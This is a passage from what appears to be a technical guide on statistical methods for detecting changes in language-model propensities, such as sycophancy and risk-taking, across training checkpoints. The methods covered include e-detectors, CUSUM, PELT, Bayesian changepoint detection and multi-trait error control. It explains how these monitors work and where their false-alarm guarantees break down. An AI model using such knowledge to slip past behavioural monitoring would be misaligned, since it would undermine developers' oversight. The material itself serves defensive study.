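The ARL guarantee requires the expected factor for each checkpoint to be at most 1, given everything the tester has already seen. Fresh random prompts satisfy this if the average score over the population of prompts is at most *m*. Testing 69 checkpoints with 400 fresh prompts each takes 27,600 prompts. If the prompts come in groups of paraphrases, the developer should place one bet on each group's average score, because the first answer in a group helps to predict the others.

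Most developers will instead reuse a fixed set of prompts, and *m* must then be at least that set's average. If the true sycophancy rates of individual prompts have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 400 prompts will typically differ from the population average by 0.75 points. A slightly smaller baseline error cut the earlier CUSUM's ARL from the intended 400 to about 150.

The developer can reuse the prompts without invalidating the guarantee if *m* is correct for the set, the answers are newly drawn, and λ is the same for all prompts at a checkpoint. The expected factor for a prompt with an average score of pᵢ is 1 + λ(pᵢ/m − 1). Because these factors are positive and average at most 1 across the set, their product is also at most 1. But if the bettor learns which prompts usually produce sycophantic answers and bets more on them, the wealth can grow even though the model's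 behavior has not changed.

When the comparison is with a reference model, the reference also needs to generate new answers at every checkpoint. If the developer reuses one stored set of answers in which the reference happened to be less sycophantic than usual, every later checkpoint will look worse by the same amount, and the e-detector will count this repeated error as new evidence.

Li avoids the problem of an unknown average by using a fixed set of human-rated answers for which the average is known exactly. He wants to tell whether a changed score comes from the tested system or from the judge, so he repeatedly draws an answer at random and has the current judge score it again. The baseline is the average difference between the original judge's stored scores and the human ratings over the whole set. Since the answers never change, only a change in the judge can change this difference.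 When Li replaced one Gemini judge with another, the procedure attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. A developer could run this procedure alongside the propensity series.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives valid bets for questions drawn with unequal but known probabilities, which lets a tester choose informative questions more often. But if some questions have a very low probability of being drawn, the bets must be smaller, which can slow detection.

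For sampled answers, the developer has to estimate the set's average, for example by repeating the 400-prompt test 50 times as described earlier. If the estimate is 10%, setting *m* three standard errors higher, at 10.6%, makes an error in the baseline unlikely to cause false alarms. However, it also increases the approximate delay in detecting a rise to 13% from 3.2 checkpoints to 5.2.

In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) use the estimated average without a margin. Their bettor can change which features it tests during monitoring, for instance by using a language model to suggest ones that may have shifted. They prove that the ARL bound holds in the limit as the baseline sample grows, and report good control with as few as 30 examples. Their proof assumes new, independent data at each step, and they treat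 methods that repeat the same test set as out of scope.

Saha and Ramdas remove the need for a baseline estimate. Their e-detector computes the evidence against each possible constant distribution and uses the smallest value, so it raises an alarm only when no single distribution fits the whole series. The ARL bound is then exact for independent observations from a constant distribution. But if the change comes soon after the first measurement, the method has little earlier data for comparison.

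## Locating a change after the run when checkpoints are unevenly spaced

Two studies applied retrospective detection, the search for changes in a finished series, to saved checkpoints of small language models. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026) dated the point at which a model began to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. *The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) looked for a sudden change in how information builds up across a model's layers. Neither study measured a propensity, so their dates are not evidence of when sycophancy or risk-taking changes. But their methods need only a list of numbers in training order, so they can be applied to propensity series, with the same problems.

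### Two methods, two dates

Manna and colleagues trained a small model based on Meta's open OPT design on 100 million words. They saved checkpoints often early in the 30,800 training steps and less often toward the end. They tested each checkpoint on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in 67 categories, with one grammatical sentence in each pair. For each category, they tracked the gap in log perplexity between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Perplexity is lower for sentences the model finds more probable.

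They dated the change in each category with two methods. Their "CUSUM" is not Page's running sum. It splits the series of *T* checkpoints after each checkpoint *t* in turn and chooses the split with the largest value of

|average of checkpoints t + 1 to T − average of checkpoints 1 to t|.

The other method came from ruptures, a Python package for retrospective change-point detection.

The two methods often disagreed widely. For sentences with causative verbs, CUSUM put the change at step 30,000 and ruptures put it at step 8,200. Across all 67 categories, CUSUM put 33 changes at or before step 1,250 and 22 at or after step 13,000. CUSUM put only three changes between steps 3,450 and 9,750, where ruptures put all 67.

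The CUSUM formula probably explains part of this. An average of few checkpoints is noisier than an average of many, so in a series of 40 checkpoints with independent noise, the difference between the averages before and after a split has a standard error more than twice as large after checkpoint 2 as in the middle. If the series rises in a straight line, the true difference is the same at every split, so noise alone determines the estimated date, which will tend to be near one end of the series. Multiplying the difference by √(t(T − t)/T) makes the noise equal at every split.

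The dates from ruptures look more consistent, but they take only five values, possibly because of a software setting. According to ruptures' *Linearly penalized segmentation (Pelt)*, the "jump" setting restricts change-points to every *k*-th position, and the reference page, *Pelt*, lists its default as 5. Manna and colleagues do not report which value they used. For a series this short, an analyst should set it to 1.

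Manna and colleagues conclude that a critical phase ends around steps 5,000 to 7,000. Only two of the 67 CUSUM dates are in that window, although CUSUM was their preferred method. The average CUSUM dates for two of the three category groups, 5,542 and 7,351, are close to the window mainly because they combine very early dates with very late ones. The model's parameters provide some separate support, since the attention layers began to differ from one another around steps 4,000 to 6,000.

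### Segment costs and penalties

Retrospective segmentation divides a series into segments and gives each a cost, which measures how poorly a single constant value fits it. For a rate with standard error σ, a natural cost is

C = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²/σ²,

where yᵢ is the rate at checkpoint *i* and ȳ is the segment's average. The lowest total cost would come from making every checkpoint its own segment. The analyst therefore adds a penalty β for each change-point and minimizes

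total cost of the segments + β × number of change-points.

PELT, short for "pruned exact linear time", finds the exact minimum. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011) introduced it. The algorithm moves through the series and stores F(v), the lowest penalized cost for the first *v* checkpoints. If the last change-point comes after checkpoint *u*, the cost is the best result up to *u*, plus the cost of the final segment, plus one penalty:

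F(v) = min over u < v of [F(u) + C(u+1, …, v) + β], starting from F(0) = −β.

PELT discards a candidate *u* once F(u) + C(u+1, …, v) is at least F(v), because a last change-point at *v* will then always do at least as well as one at *u*. This saves time on long series, but nineteen checkpoints have only 262,144 possible segmentations, so a computer could check them all.

The choice of penalty matters more. In a constructed example, a developer measures sycophancy at 19 checkpoints with a standard error of 1.5 points. The rates at the first 11 checkpoints are 10, 9, 11.5, 10, 8.5, 10.5, 16, 9.5, 11, 9 and 10 percent. The rates at the other eight are 13.5, 15, 12.5, 14.5, 13, 15.5, 14 and 14 percent. The true rate changes after checkpoint 11, and the 16% at checkpoint 7 is an outlier.

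With no change-points, the cost is 47.5. A change-point after checkpoint 11 reduces it to 21.7, and adding two more to isolate the outlier reduces it to 6.6. The lowest penalty in the table is 2 ln 19, or 5.9, a common choice for 19 points.

| Penalty per change-point | Change-points, no minimum segment length | Change-points, at least three checkpoints per segment |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | after 6, 7 and 11 | after 11 |
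| 10 | after 11 | after 11 |
| 30 | none | none |

The minimum segment length prevents PELT from reporting an outlier as two changes, but it would also hide a real change that lasted only one or two checkpoints.

Real series can be just as sensitive to the penalty. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), the number of change-points in one series fell from 22 to 12 to 5 as the penalty increased. An analyst should therefore report results for a range of penalties, and the method in *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) can compute these results efficiently. In the constructed series with the minimum length, every penalty from 3 to 25 gives the same single change, after checkpoint 11.

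The penalty also has to match the scale of the data. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) applied PELT to monthly shares of discussion topics on Reddit, found no change-point at any penalty from 5 to 50, and concluded that the change was gradual. But shares lie between 0 and 1, so their squared deviations are small, and even an abrupt change might not reduce the cost by 5. Dividing by σ², as in the formula above, avoids this problem.

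### A change at step 256 that depends on one value

Rahbar applied PELT to 19 checkpoints from Pythia, a public family of models released with their training checkpoints. They were at step 0, at steps doubling from 1 to 512 and from 1,000 to 64,000, and at step 143,000. At each checkpoint, he trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information from every layer. His index measures how steeply their accuracy rises from layer to layer.

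In the model with 410 million parameters, PELT reported a change at step 256. The index averaged 39.6 before it and 66.0 afterward. The increase comes from a single value at step 1,000, where the index was close to 300, the cap Rahbar set on the fit. He considers this value a likely artifact. If step 256 begins the later segment, the other nine values in that segment average about 40. Even with the outlier included, the two averages differ by less than one standard error, judging by the spread within the segments.

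PELT reported no change in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, although the model's index was between 100 and 291 from step 128 to step 1,000 and close to zero from step 4,000. With a squared-error cost and the same penalty, that drop should have been easier to detect than the change in the smaller model. The results must therefore depend on a different cost function or penalty, but Rahbar specifies only the minimum segment length of three checkpoints and doesn't name the software. With the default setting in ruptures, PELT could place change-points in this series only after steps 8, 256 and 8,000.

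The minimum length of three checkpoints covers two training steps at the beginning of this series and 111,000 at the end. The latest change-point PELT could report is between steps 16,000 and 32,000, so it could not correctly date a change in the last 78% of training.

### Choosing a clock

When PELT fits a constant value to each segment, it uses the order of the checkpoints but not their spacing, so it finds the same change points whether the horizontal axis shows steps, tokens or the logarithm of steps. The choice of axis does matter when the analyst decides whether a change was sudden.

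Suppose a sycophancy rate rises in a straight line from 10% at step 0 to 24% at step 143,000, and the analyst measures it at Rahbar's 19 checkpoints. The first 15 rates are all within 0.8 points of 10%, and the last four are 11.6%, 13.1%, 16.3% and 24%. Plotted by checkpoint number, the series looks flat and then climbs steeply. With a standard error of 1.5 points, a penalty of 5.9 and a minimum length of three, PELT places a change between steps 16,000 and 32,000 even if the measurements contain no noise, although the rate rises no faster there than elsewhere. Conversely, a rate that rises by the same amount with each doubling of the steps looks like an early jump on a linear step axis.

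An analyst can check for this by plotting the series against several measures of training progress. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) found that an abrupt change in how a model learned syntax remained abrupt when plotted against training steps, the parameters' distance from their starting values, their overall magnitude, or the approximate length of their path. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) also reported a sudden change in vocabulary use on an ordinary step axis, in a model with 3.6 million parameters.

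Tokens are a better default measure of training progress than steps if the batch size changes, because they count how much text the model has processed. Neither accounts for the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Manna and colleagues list a warm-up period of 32,000 steps, longer than their whole run, so the learning rate was still rising when training stopped. The first 6,000 steps were 19% of the run, but if the rate rose linearly, as is usual, they contributed less than 4% of the learning rate summed over all steps.

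If the rate changes gradually, the analyst can fit connected straight lines instead of constant levels. The *cpop* software (Fearnhead and Grose, 2022) does this, accepts uneven spacing and unequal noise, and can place a change in slope between two checkpoints. The result depends on how training time is measured, as does the result of a Bayesian method whose prior makes a change more likely in a longer gap.

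### Intervals and delays in steps

Saved checkpoints can locate an abrupt change only to the interval between two consecutive checkpoints. Pythia's developers saved none between steps 128 and 256, so no later test can locate a change more precisely within that interval. In the short fine-tuning runs of *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the uncertainty about when a change happened is one-eighth of the run.

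Detection delays should also be reported as ranges. If the last unchanged checkpoint is at step *a*, the first changed one at *b* and the alarm at *c*, the delay is between *c* − *b* and *c* − *a* steps. On Rahbar's schedule, an alarm at the third changed checkpoint means a delay of 744 to 872 steps if the change came between steps 128 and 256, and 111,000 to 127,000 steps if it came between steps 16,000 and 32,000.

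If a change is equally likely at any step, the average wait for the next checkpoint on this schedule is about 26,600 steps. Nineteen evenly spaced checkpoints would reduce it to about 4,000. Dense early checkpoints are useful for studying how a model first learns, but they do little to help monitor the rest of the run. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses a compromise for OLMo 3, with checkpoints that are dense at the beginning and end of each training stage before instruction tuning and sparse in the middle. The dense checkpoints at the end of each stage also help to distinguish a change at a stage boundary from one shortly before it.

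### Finding changes nobody thought to measure

All these methods require someone to choose a behavior first. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, had earlier proposed comparing everything a model might answer to a prompt. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of a text *x*, averaged over the *L* checkpoints before a point in training and the *L* checkpoints after it. The score they mainly use is equivalent to

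D = ½ Σ (p(x) − q(x))²/(p(x) + q(x)),

summed over all possible texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common. In practice, the analyst estimates it from sampled texts and the probabilities the models assign to them. Peaks in D are candidate changes.

Arnold and colleagues applied this to Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, sampling 1,536 ten-token outputs for each prompt at each checkpoint. With very short prompts, such as "I" or "?", and *L* = 1, the score peaked near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. At each peak, a single checkpoint behaved differently and the next almost returned to the earlier behavior. A larger *L* reduces the effect of such outliers. Some peaks came at different times for different prompts, so a developer looking for unexpected changes would need a wide range of prompts.

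The method assumes evenly spaced checkpoints. For small differences, the score D grows roughly with the square of the change. For a yes-or-no behavior, a rise from 10% to 13% gives a D of 0.0022, while a rise from 10% to 16% gives 0.0080. If a model drifts steadily, a gap four times as long gives a score about 16 times as high, so a peak may reflect only a long gap. Dividing √D by the length of the gap corrects for this as long as D is far below 1.

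Someone also has to read the outputs to find out whether a peak reflects a new tendency or only a new way of formatting answers. Ten tokens are often too few to show sycophancy. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), a later method for deployed models, compares numerical representations of the responses instead, which would suit longer answers better. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts on which a model's most likely next tokens are tied. This method, like the log-probability tracking mentioned earlier, is too sensitive for comparing training checkpoints.

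### Narrowing the interval by bisection

An analyst who has tested only some of the saved checkpoints can narrow down when a change occurred by testing more. Suppose a rate changed from 10% to 13% between steps 64,000 and 143,000 of a Pythia run. There are 78 untested checkpoints in between, one every 1,000 steps. The analyst tests one near the middle. If the rate there is above 11.5%, the analyst concludes that the change came earlier; otherwise, that it came later. Repeating this on the remaining interval narrows it to 1,000 steps in at most seven tests.

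Each test in the search needs more prompts than usual because one wrong result sends the search in the wrong direction. With 400 prompts, each test has at least a 16% chance of error, so the chance of at least one error in seven tests is about 70% or more. With 3,600 prompts per test, that chance is below 3%. This takes 25,200 answers, compared with 280,800 for testing all 78 checkpoints with 3,600 prompts each. *Optimistic search* (2020) describes a related search that evaluates only a few possible split points. This reduces computation but not the number of prompts, because evaluating each split requires measurements from the whole series.

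More prompts don't help if the model itself fluctuates between checkpoints. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) tested closely spaced checkpoints to choose which ones to release, and the scores ranged from 14 to 19 out of 19. Some of that spread must be noise from having so few tasks. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) averages over several checkpoints because typical differences of a few points on BLiMP were smaller than the variation between checkpoints of one run. For the same reason, the analyst should test two or three neighboring checkpoints at each stage of the bisection and average the results.

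Before starting the search, the analyst should retest both ends of the interval with new prompts, because choosing the largest jump in a noisy series tends to exaggerate it. After the search, the analyst should compare the last two neighboring checkpoints directly. If they differ by about 3 points, most of the change happened within 1,000 steps. If they differ by much less, the change was gradual, and the search has found only where the rate crossed 11.5%. The search requires the intermediate checkpoints, so they are worth keeping until the tests for that stage are complete.

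## Bayesian change detection on a risk-taking series

When a score jumps at the latest checkpoint, the developer wants to know how likely it is that the model has changed. Bayesian methods provide that probability, while control charts and e-detectors only limit false alarms. To use Bayesian methods, the developer first has to state priors, which are assumptions about how often changes occur and how large they tend to be.

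In this constructed example, a developer gives each checkpoint 200 new gambles, each with a safe and a risky option. The model chooses the risky option 60 times (30%) at each of the first five checkpoints and 84 times (42%) at the sixth. The sixth rate is 3.7 binomial standard errors above 30%, so a Shewhart chart would raise an alarm.

### Run lengths and the hazard

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes an algorithm that tracks the run length, which is the number of earlier checkpoints since the last change. At the sixth checkpoint, the run length is 0 if the model changed just before it and 5 if the model has never changed. The algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates them all at each checkpoint.

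The update needs the hazard, hₜ, which is the prior probability of a change between checkpoint *t* − 1 and checkpoint *t*. Let wₜ(r) be the joint probability of run length *r* and all the counts up to checkpoint *t*. Either the current run continues or a new one begins:

wₜ(r + 1) = wₜ₋₁(r) × (1 − hₜ) × P(xₜ | current run)

wₜ(0) = [sum of all wₜ₋₁(r)] × hₜ × P(xₜ | new run)

Dividing each wₜ(r) by their total gives the probability of each run length.

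These formulas place the newest checkpoint in the new run, as *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) does. In Adams and MacKay's published algorithm, a run length of 0 means that the change comes after the newest measurement. With a constant hazard, the probability of run length 0 then always equals the hazard, whatever the data. A developer who implements that version should chart the probability of run length 1, because the probability of run length 0 will be a flat line.

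Adams and MacKay used a constant hazard in their three examples. According to *Sequential Kalman filter for fast online changepoint detection in longitudinal health records* (2023), users typically hold it fixed even though the method allows a different value at each time point. For unevenly spaced checkpoints, a fixed hazard would make a change as likely in a gap of 500 steps as in one of 5,000. If changes instead occur at a constant rate of λ per training step, the probability of no change in Δ steps is exp(−λΔ), so

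h = 1 − exp(−λΔ).

Industrial statisticians make the same assumption when they decide how often to inspect a process, as in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024). With one expected change per 10,000 steps, the hazard is 4.9% for a gap of 500 steps and 39.3% for a gap of 5,000. The unit of time matters because a constant rate per step is not a constant rate per token.

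The developer can also account for training stages. If a new stage begins within the gap and has its own probability *b* of changing the behavior, the hazard becomes 1 − (1 − b)exp(−λΔ). If *b* is 30%, the hazard for the 500-step gap rises from 4.9% to 33%.

### The evidence from the sixth checkpoint

The algorithm also needs the probability of the new count under each possible run. If the rate were known, this would be the binomial probability. The developer has only an estimate, so the calculation averages the binomial probability over all plausible rates. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the result is the beta-binomial formula:

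P(x) = C(n, x) × B(a + x, b + n − x)/B(a, b).

Here *a* is one plus the number of risky choices so far in the run, *b* is one plus the number of safe choices, and B is the beta function, which most statistical software includes.

The first five checkpoints contain 300 risky and 700 safe choices, so *a* is 301 and *b* is 701. If the run continues, the probability of exactly 84 risky choices is 0.000259. If a new run has begun, *a* and *b* are both 1, and every count from 0 to 200 has the same probability, 1/201 or 0.00498. Dividing the second probability by the first gives a Bayes factor of 19.2, which measures the strength of the evidence for a change.

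To get the probability of a change, the developer multiplies the Bayes factor by the prior odds, h/(1 − h), and converts the resulting posterior odds to a probability. After a gap of 500 steps, the posterior odds are 0.051 × 19.2 = 0.98, a probability of about 50%. After 5,000 steps, they are 0.649 × 19.2 = 12.4, or about 93%. Both calculations use the same 84 risky choices, so the probabilities differ only because of the length of the gap.

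This short calculation assumes that nothing changed among the first five checkpoints. The full recursion, with gaps of 500 steps throughout, also allows for earlier changes. It gives probabilities of about 49% for a change just before checkpoint 6, 49% for no change at all, and 3% for an earlier change.

A seventh checkpoint, 500 steps later, would help considerably. If the model makes 80 risky choices there, the probability of no change falls to 11%, the probability of a change between checkpoints 5 and 6 rises to 85%, and the remaining 4% is spread over other dates. If it makes 60 instead, the probability of a change between checkpoints 5 and 6 falls to about 4%, and the count of 84 looks like an outlier. A CUSUM chart estimates only a single date for the change, while the run-length probabilities also show how uncertain that date is.

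### How the answer depends on the assumptions

Under a uniform prior on the new rate, a change to 90% is as likely as a change to 42%. Most of the prior probability is on rates that are very unlikely to produce 84 risky choices, which weakens the evidence for a change. The table shows the results of the short calculation for other priors.

| Prior on the rate after a change | Bayes factor | Change probability after 500 steps | After 5,000 steps |
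|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0% to 100% | 19.2 | 50% | 93% |
| Centered on 30%, standard deviation 10 points: Beta(6, 14) | 34.8 | 64% | 96% |
| Centered on 30%, standard deviation 4.6 points: Beta(30, 70) | 15.0 | 44% | 91% |
| Uniform from 30% to 60% | 63.9 | 77% | 98% |
| Nearly all weight close to 0% or 100%: Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 0.39 | 2% | 20% |

The Bayes factor is at most 220 for any prior on the new rate, and a developer who predicted exactly 42% would get that value. The last row shows that a prior that looks uninformative can make the jump count as evidence against a change.

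Ross (2013), in *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters*, simulated waiting times whose rate changed after 50 observations. With the flattest prior he tried, the Bayesian method never detected the change. This is an example of Lindley's paradox, in which spreading a prior more thinly over possible new values makes it harder to favor a change over no change.

The assumed hazard has a similarly large effect on the change probability. With the uniform prior and a gap of 500 steps, the probability is 16% if the developer expects one change per 50,000 steps and 84% if they expect one per 2,000.

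Underestimating the noise can matter even more. The beta-binomial formula allows for uncertainty about the rate but treats the gambles as independent. With a design effect of 2, the 200 choices carry only as much information as about 100 independent ones, and halving every count reduces the Bayes factor from 19.2 to 1.9. The change probability after 500 steps is then only 9%. A developer should therefore measure the noise, as Kaplan did, before refining the priors.

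### A fitted parameter with a known standard error

If the developer tracks a fitted parameter instead of a rate, a normal distribution replaces the beta-binomial. Suppose each estimate *y* has a known standard error *s*, and the developer's current belief about the true value has mean *m* and variance *v*. The next estimate then has a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance v + s². After observing it, the developer updates the belief:

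1/v′ = 1/v + 1/s², m′ = v′ × (m/v + y/s²).

In a constructed example, five estimates of Buchanan and Foster's risk-aversion parameter average 0.0090, each with a standard error of 0.0005. The sixth is 0.0075, which indicates less risk aversion. The prior for each new run has mean 0.007 and standard deviation 0.002, roughly covering the range Buchanan and Foster found across twelve models. The Bayes factor for a change is 9.8, which gives a change probability of 33% after 500 steps and 86% after 5,000.

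If the developer entered half the correct standard error, the Bayes factor would rise to about 380,000. Understating the error is a real danger with Buchanan and Foster's standard errors for open models, because they measure only fit.

Adams and MacKay assume that the values before and after a change are independent. *Bagel* (Yang, Fearnhead and Grose, 2026) allows the new value to depend on the old one, so a developer can specify that small shifts are more likely than large ones. The method also covers changes in slope, which suits a propensity that starts to drift rather than jump. But it considers at most one change, so the developer has to restart it after an alarm.

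### From a probability to an alarm

The change probability needed for an alarm depends on the costs. Suppose a false alarm costs F, for example in computing time while the run is paused, and each checkpoint of delay after a real change costs D. If the change probability is *p*, raising an alarm now has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. If the next checkpoint is certain to settle the question, waiting for it costs pD. The developer should therefore raise an alarm when

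p > F/(F + D).

If the loss from a false alarm is four times the loss from one checkpoint of delay, D, the alarm threshold is 80%. At that threshold, the developer in the example would raise an alarm after a gap of 5,000 steps but not after 500. If it takes about four checkpoints to confirm whether the model has changed, the loss from waiting is up to 4D and the threshold drops to roughly 50%. D is also larger when the next checkpoint is further away, because a changed model trains for longer before it is checked again. These loss values are invented, and the section on activation monitors covers measured ones.

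In the 1960s, Albert Shiryaev solved a version of this problem that includes all future checkpoints. As Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain, the best rule raises an alarm the first time the change probability reaches a fixed threshold. The probability follows a simple recursion. If p is the previous value, the chance that the model has changed by the next checkpoint, before anyone tests it, is q = p + (1 − p)h. After the test, it becomes

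p′ = qL/(qL + 1 − q),

where L is the likelihood ratio of the new measurement. These are the same likelihood ratios whose logarithms the CUSUM adds up. Applied to the earlier sycophancy series with a hazard of 2% per checkpoint, the recursion gives 18% at checkpoint 7, before the change, and 74% at checkpoint 12, the second after it. It reaches 98% at checkpoint 14, so a threshold of 95% would raise the alarm at the same checkpoint as the CUSUM.

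The optimal threshold can be much lower than F/(F + D). *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) calculates it for a continuous stream of measurements with a hazard of 0.05 per unit of time. When one unit of delay is half as bad as a false alarm, the optimal threshold is 17%, compared with 67% from the formula. When it is twice as bad, the optimal threshold is 3%, compared with 33%. The formula assumes that one more unit of time will settle the question, but in this model evidence accumulates slowly, so waiting for certainty would incur a large delay penalty.

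Shiryaev's proof depends on strong assumptions:

- The measurements are independent, and their distributions before and after the change are known.
- The hazard is the same at every checkpoint.
- Every false alarm has the same cost, and the cost of delay grows in proportion to its length.
- Monitoring ends at the first alarm.

The risk-taking example violates at least the first two, because the new rate is unknown and the gaps may differ. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, notes that a fixed threshold on the change probability is no longer optimal when the distribution after the change is unknown. In *Remarks on Bayesian Control Charts*, Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi (2017) object to a wider claim in the quality-control literature that Bayesian charts are always the most economical choice, pointing out that Taylor published a counterexample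 in 1965.

According to Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, the rule still comes close to the best possible delay for a wide range of priors and for some dependent data when false alarms are very rare. But each extra checkpoint of delay may do more harm than the one before, for instance if later training builds on the changed behavior. For harm that grows exponentially with delay, Halme and Koivunen describe a modified CUSUM that adds a constant to the running sum at every checkpoint, so it raises an alarm sooner.

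### The dispute over false alarms

The main argument for Bayesian detection is that it can directly use what developers know before the run. They know when the data mixture will change, how long each gap between checkpoints is, and roughly how far a propensity moved in earlier runs. An ordinary control chart uses this information only indirectly, through the developer's choice of limits or the shift to look for.

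In one of Ross's simulated comparisons, a Bayesian method with an accurate prior needed 68 observations on average to detect a change and gave false positives in 2% of runs. A likelihood-ratio chart without a prior needed 76 and gave false positives in 14%. With a nearly flat prior, the Bayesian method needed at least 115 observations, although it had fewer false positives than the chart. Ross concludes that the Bayesian approach is usually better with good prior knowledge and that the chart is safer without it.

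The main objection is that the limit on false alarms holds only on average, over runs in which changes occur as often as the prior says. If a training recipe never changes the behavior, every alarm is false. When changes do occur that often, a threshold of 95% keeps the estimated chance that an alarm is false to at most 5%, so on average no more than 5% of runs have a false alarm. The real figure can be lower. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a shift of one standard deviation with a hazard of 1%, and a threshold of 90% produced false alarms in 5.9% of runs instead of the permitted 10%.

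A developer can still limit the chance of a false alarm in that case. Suppose the threshold is 1 − α and the expected number of changes during the run is *k* under the prior, so the prior probability of no change is exp(−k). When no change occurs, the chance of a false alarm is at most α × exp(k), provided the model of the unchanged behavior is correct. With a threshold of 95%, this limit is 14% for one expected change and 37% for two. For three, it exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee.

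False alarms are also more likely after longer gaps between checkpoints. Suppose the developer in the risk-taking example raises an alarm at 50% and the rate has not changed. The sixth checkpoint would trigger a false alarm about 0.1% of the time after a gap of 500 steps and 1.7% after a gap of 5,000. This difference is sensible if changes are more common in long gaps, but a developer who doubts this prior may prefer limits that give every checkpoint the same false-alarm rate.

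Much of the disagreement disappears if the developer uses simulation to set the threshold. They simulate several thousand runs with no change, using the real checkpoint schedule, number of gambles and measured noise. They then apply the detector to each run and record the highest change probability it reaches. The threshold is the value that this maximum exceeds in only 5% of runs. A second set of simulations, with changes of different sizes, shows how long detection takes.

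Yang, Fearnhead and Grose set their threshold this way, using data without a change. They show that if the prior probability of a change is constant over time, the value of that probability then doesn't affect when the alarm comes, because a different value leads to a different threshold. The prior on the size of the change still affects the delay, and calibration can't correct a bad noise model.

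Halme and Koivunen simulated several methods, each calibrated to an ARL of 1,000. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, which occurred when the change was present from the start. Two versions of Shiryaev's rule detected many later changes faster than the CUSUM, even though they assumed very different hazards (one change per 50 observations and one per 1,000). The Bayesian rule is therefore a reasonable choice for a long training stage that usually starts normally, while the CUSUM is better when a change is likely at the first checkpoint and the developer has no reliable prior for it.

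The developer should fix the priors before the run and save them with the test. Otherwise, after seeing the sixth checkpoint, someone who wanted to continue training could choose a prior that gives a 2% probability of change, and someone who wanted to stop could choose one that gives 77%.

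## Watching fifty traits at once

Each chart so far follows one trait, but a developer may want to follow dozens. The propensity battery by Romero and colleagues, for example, covers 28. An unchanged trait on a Shewhart chart has a 0.27% chance of crossing the three-standard-error limits at any checkpoint. With fifty independent traits, the chance that at least one crosses the limits at a given checkpoint is 1 − 0.9973⁵⁰, or about 13%, so the first false alarm comes after about eight checkpoints on average. A 69-checkpoint run would produce about nine false alarms.

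Widening the limits fixes this, but makes a Shewhart chart much slower to detect changes. An ARL of 370 for all fifty traits together requires limits at 4.04 standard errors. The average delay in detecting the earlier rise in sycophancy, from 10% to 13%, then grows from about 5 checkpoints to about 29. Charts that accumulate evidence slow down much less, because they need only a few more checkpoints to reach even a much higher threshold.

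### What counts as an error

Suppose a developer reports that five traits have changed, and one of them has not. Statisticians can count this error in several ways:

- The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that a report contains at least one false change.
- The per-family error rate (PFER) is the expected number of false changes in a report.
- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported changes that are false, with an empty report counted as zero.

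The example report counts as 1 toward the FWER and PFER but 0.2 toward the FDR. The PFER is never smaller than the FWER, which is never smaller than the FDR, so a limit on the PFER also limits the others. If a single false report could stop the run, the developer should limit the FWER or PFER. If each reported trait only leads to a follow-up test, the FDR is more useful because it is the expected share of those tests that will be wasted.

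Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that any procedure with a finite ARL has a worst-case FDR and FWER of one. The worst case is a run in which no trait ever changes and the developer reports at the first alarm. With a finite ARL, an alarm is certain to come eventually, and every trait in that report is a false discovery. Raising the ARL to 10,000 checkpoints delays the false report but doesn't prevent it.

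### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore allow the error to grow with the length of monitoring. They define

error over patience = error rate at the time of the report / expected number of checkpoints until the report,

and take the largest value over all possible change times and stopping rules. If this value is at most α, a developer who expects to monitor for at most B checkpoints has an error rate of at most αB. To keep the error rate below a budget *q*, the developer sets α = q/B.

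Their procedures run one e-detector per trait. While a trait is unchanged, the expected value of its e-detector is at most the expected number of checkpoints so far. With K traits, the e-detector version of the Bonferroni rule reports every trait whose e-detector reaches K/α, which limits the PFER to αB.

For a budget of 0.1 over 40 expected checkpoints, α is 0.0025. The threshold is 400 for one trait and 20,000 for fifty. In the earlier sycophancy example, the logarithm of the evidence grew by 1.85 per checkpoint after the change, so the higher threshold adds ln(50)/1.85, or about two checkpoints, to the delay, which rises from roughly 3.2 checkpoints to 5.4. If the developer might monitor for 69 checkpoints instead of 40, the threshold for fifty traits rises to 34,500, which adds only 0.3 checkpoints to the delay.

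Ending the run at a fixed checkpoint also removes most of the conflict with the ARL. A developer who reports at the first alarm, or at checkpoint 40 if there is none, doesn't wait long enough for a false alarm to become certain. The budget of 0.1 then limits the ordinary FDR to 10%, even when the developer reports at the first alarm. The impossibility result matters more when monitoring has no end date, as with a model already in use.

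A high ARL alone does not give this protection. A rule that raises a false alarm at the first checkpoint in half of all runs and at checkpoint 799 in the rest has an ARL of 400. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) shows that a threshold on an e-detector rules out such a pattern.

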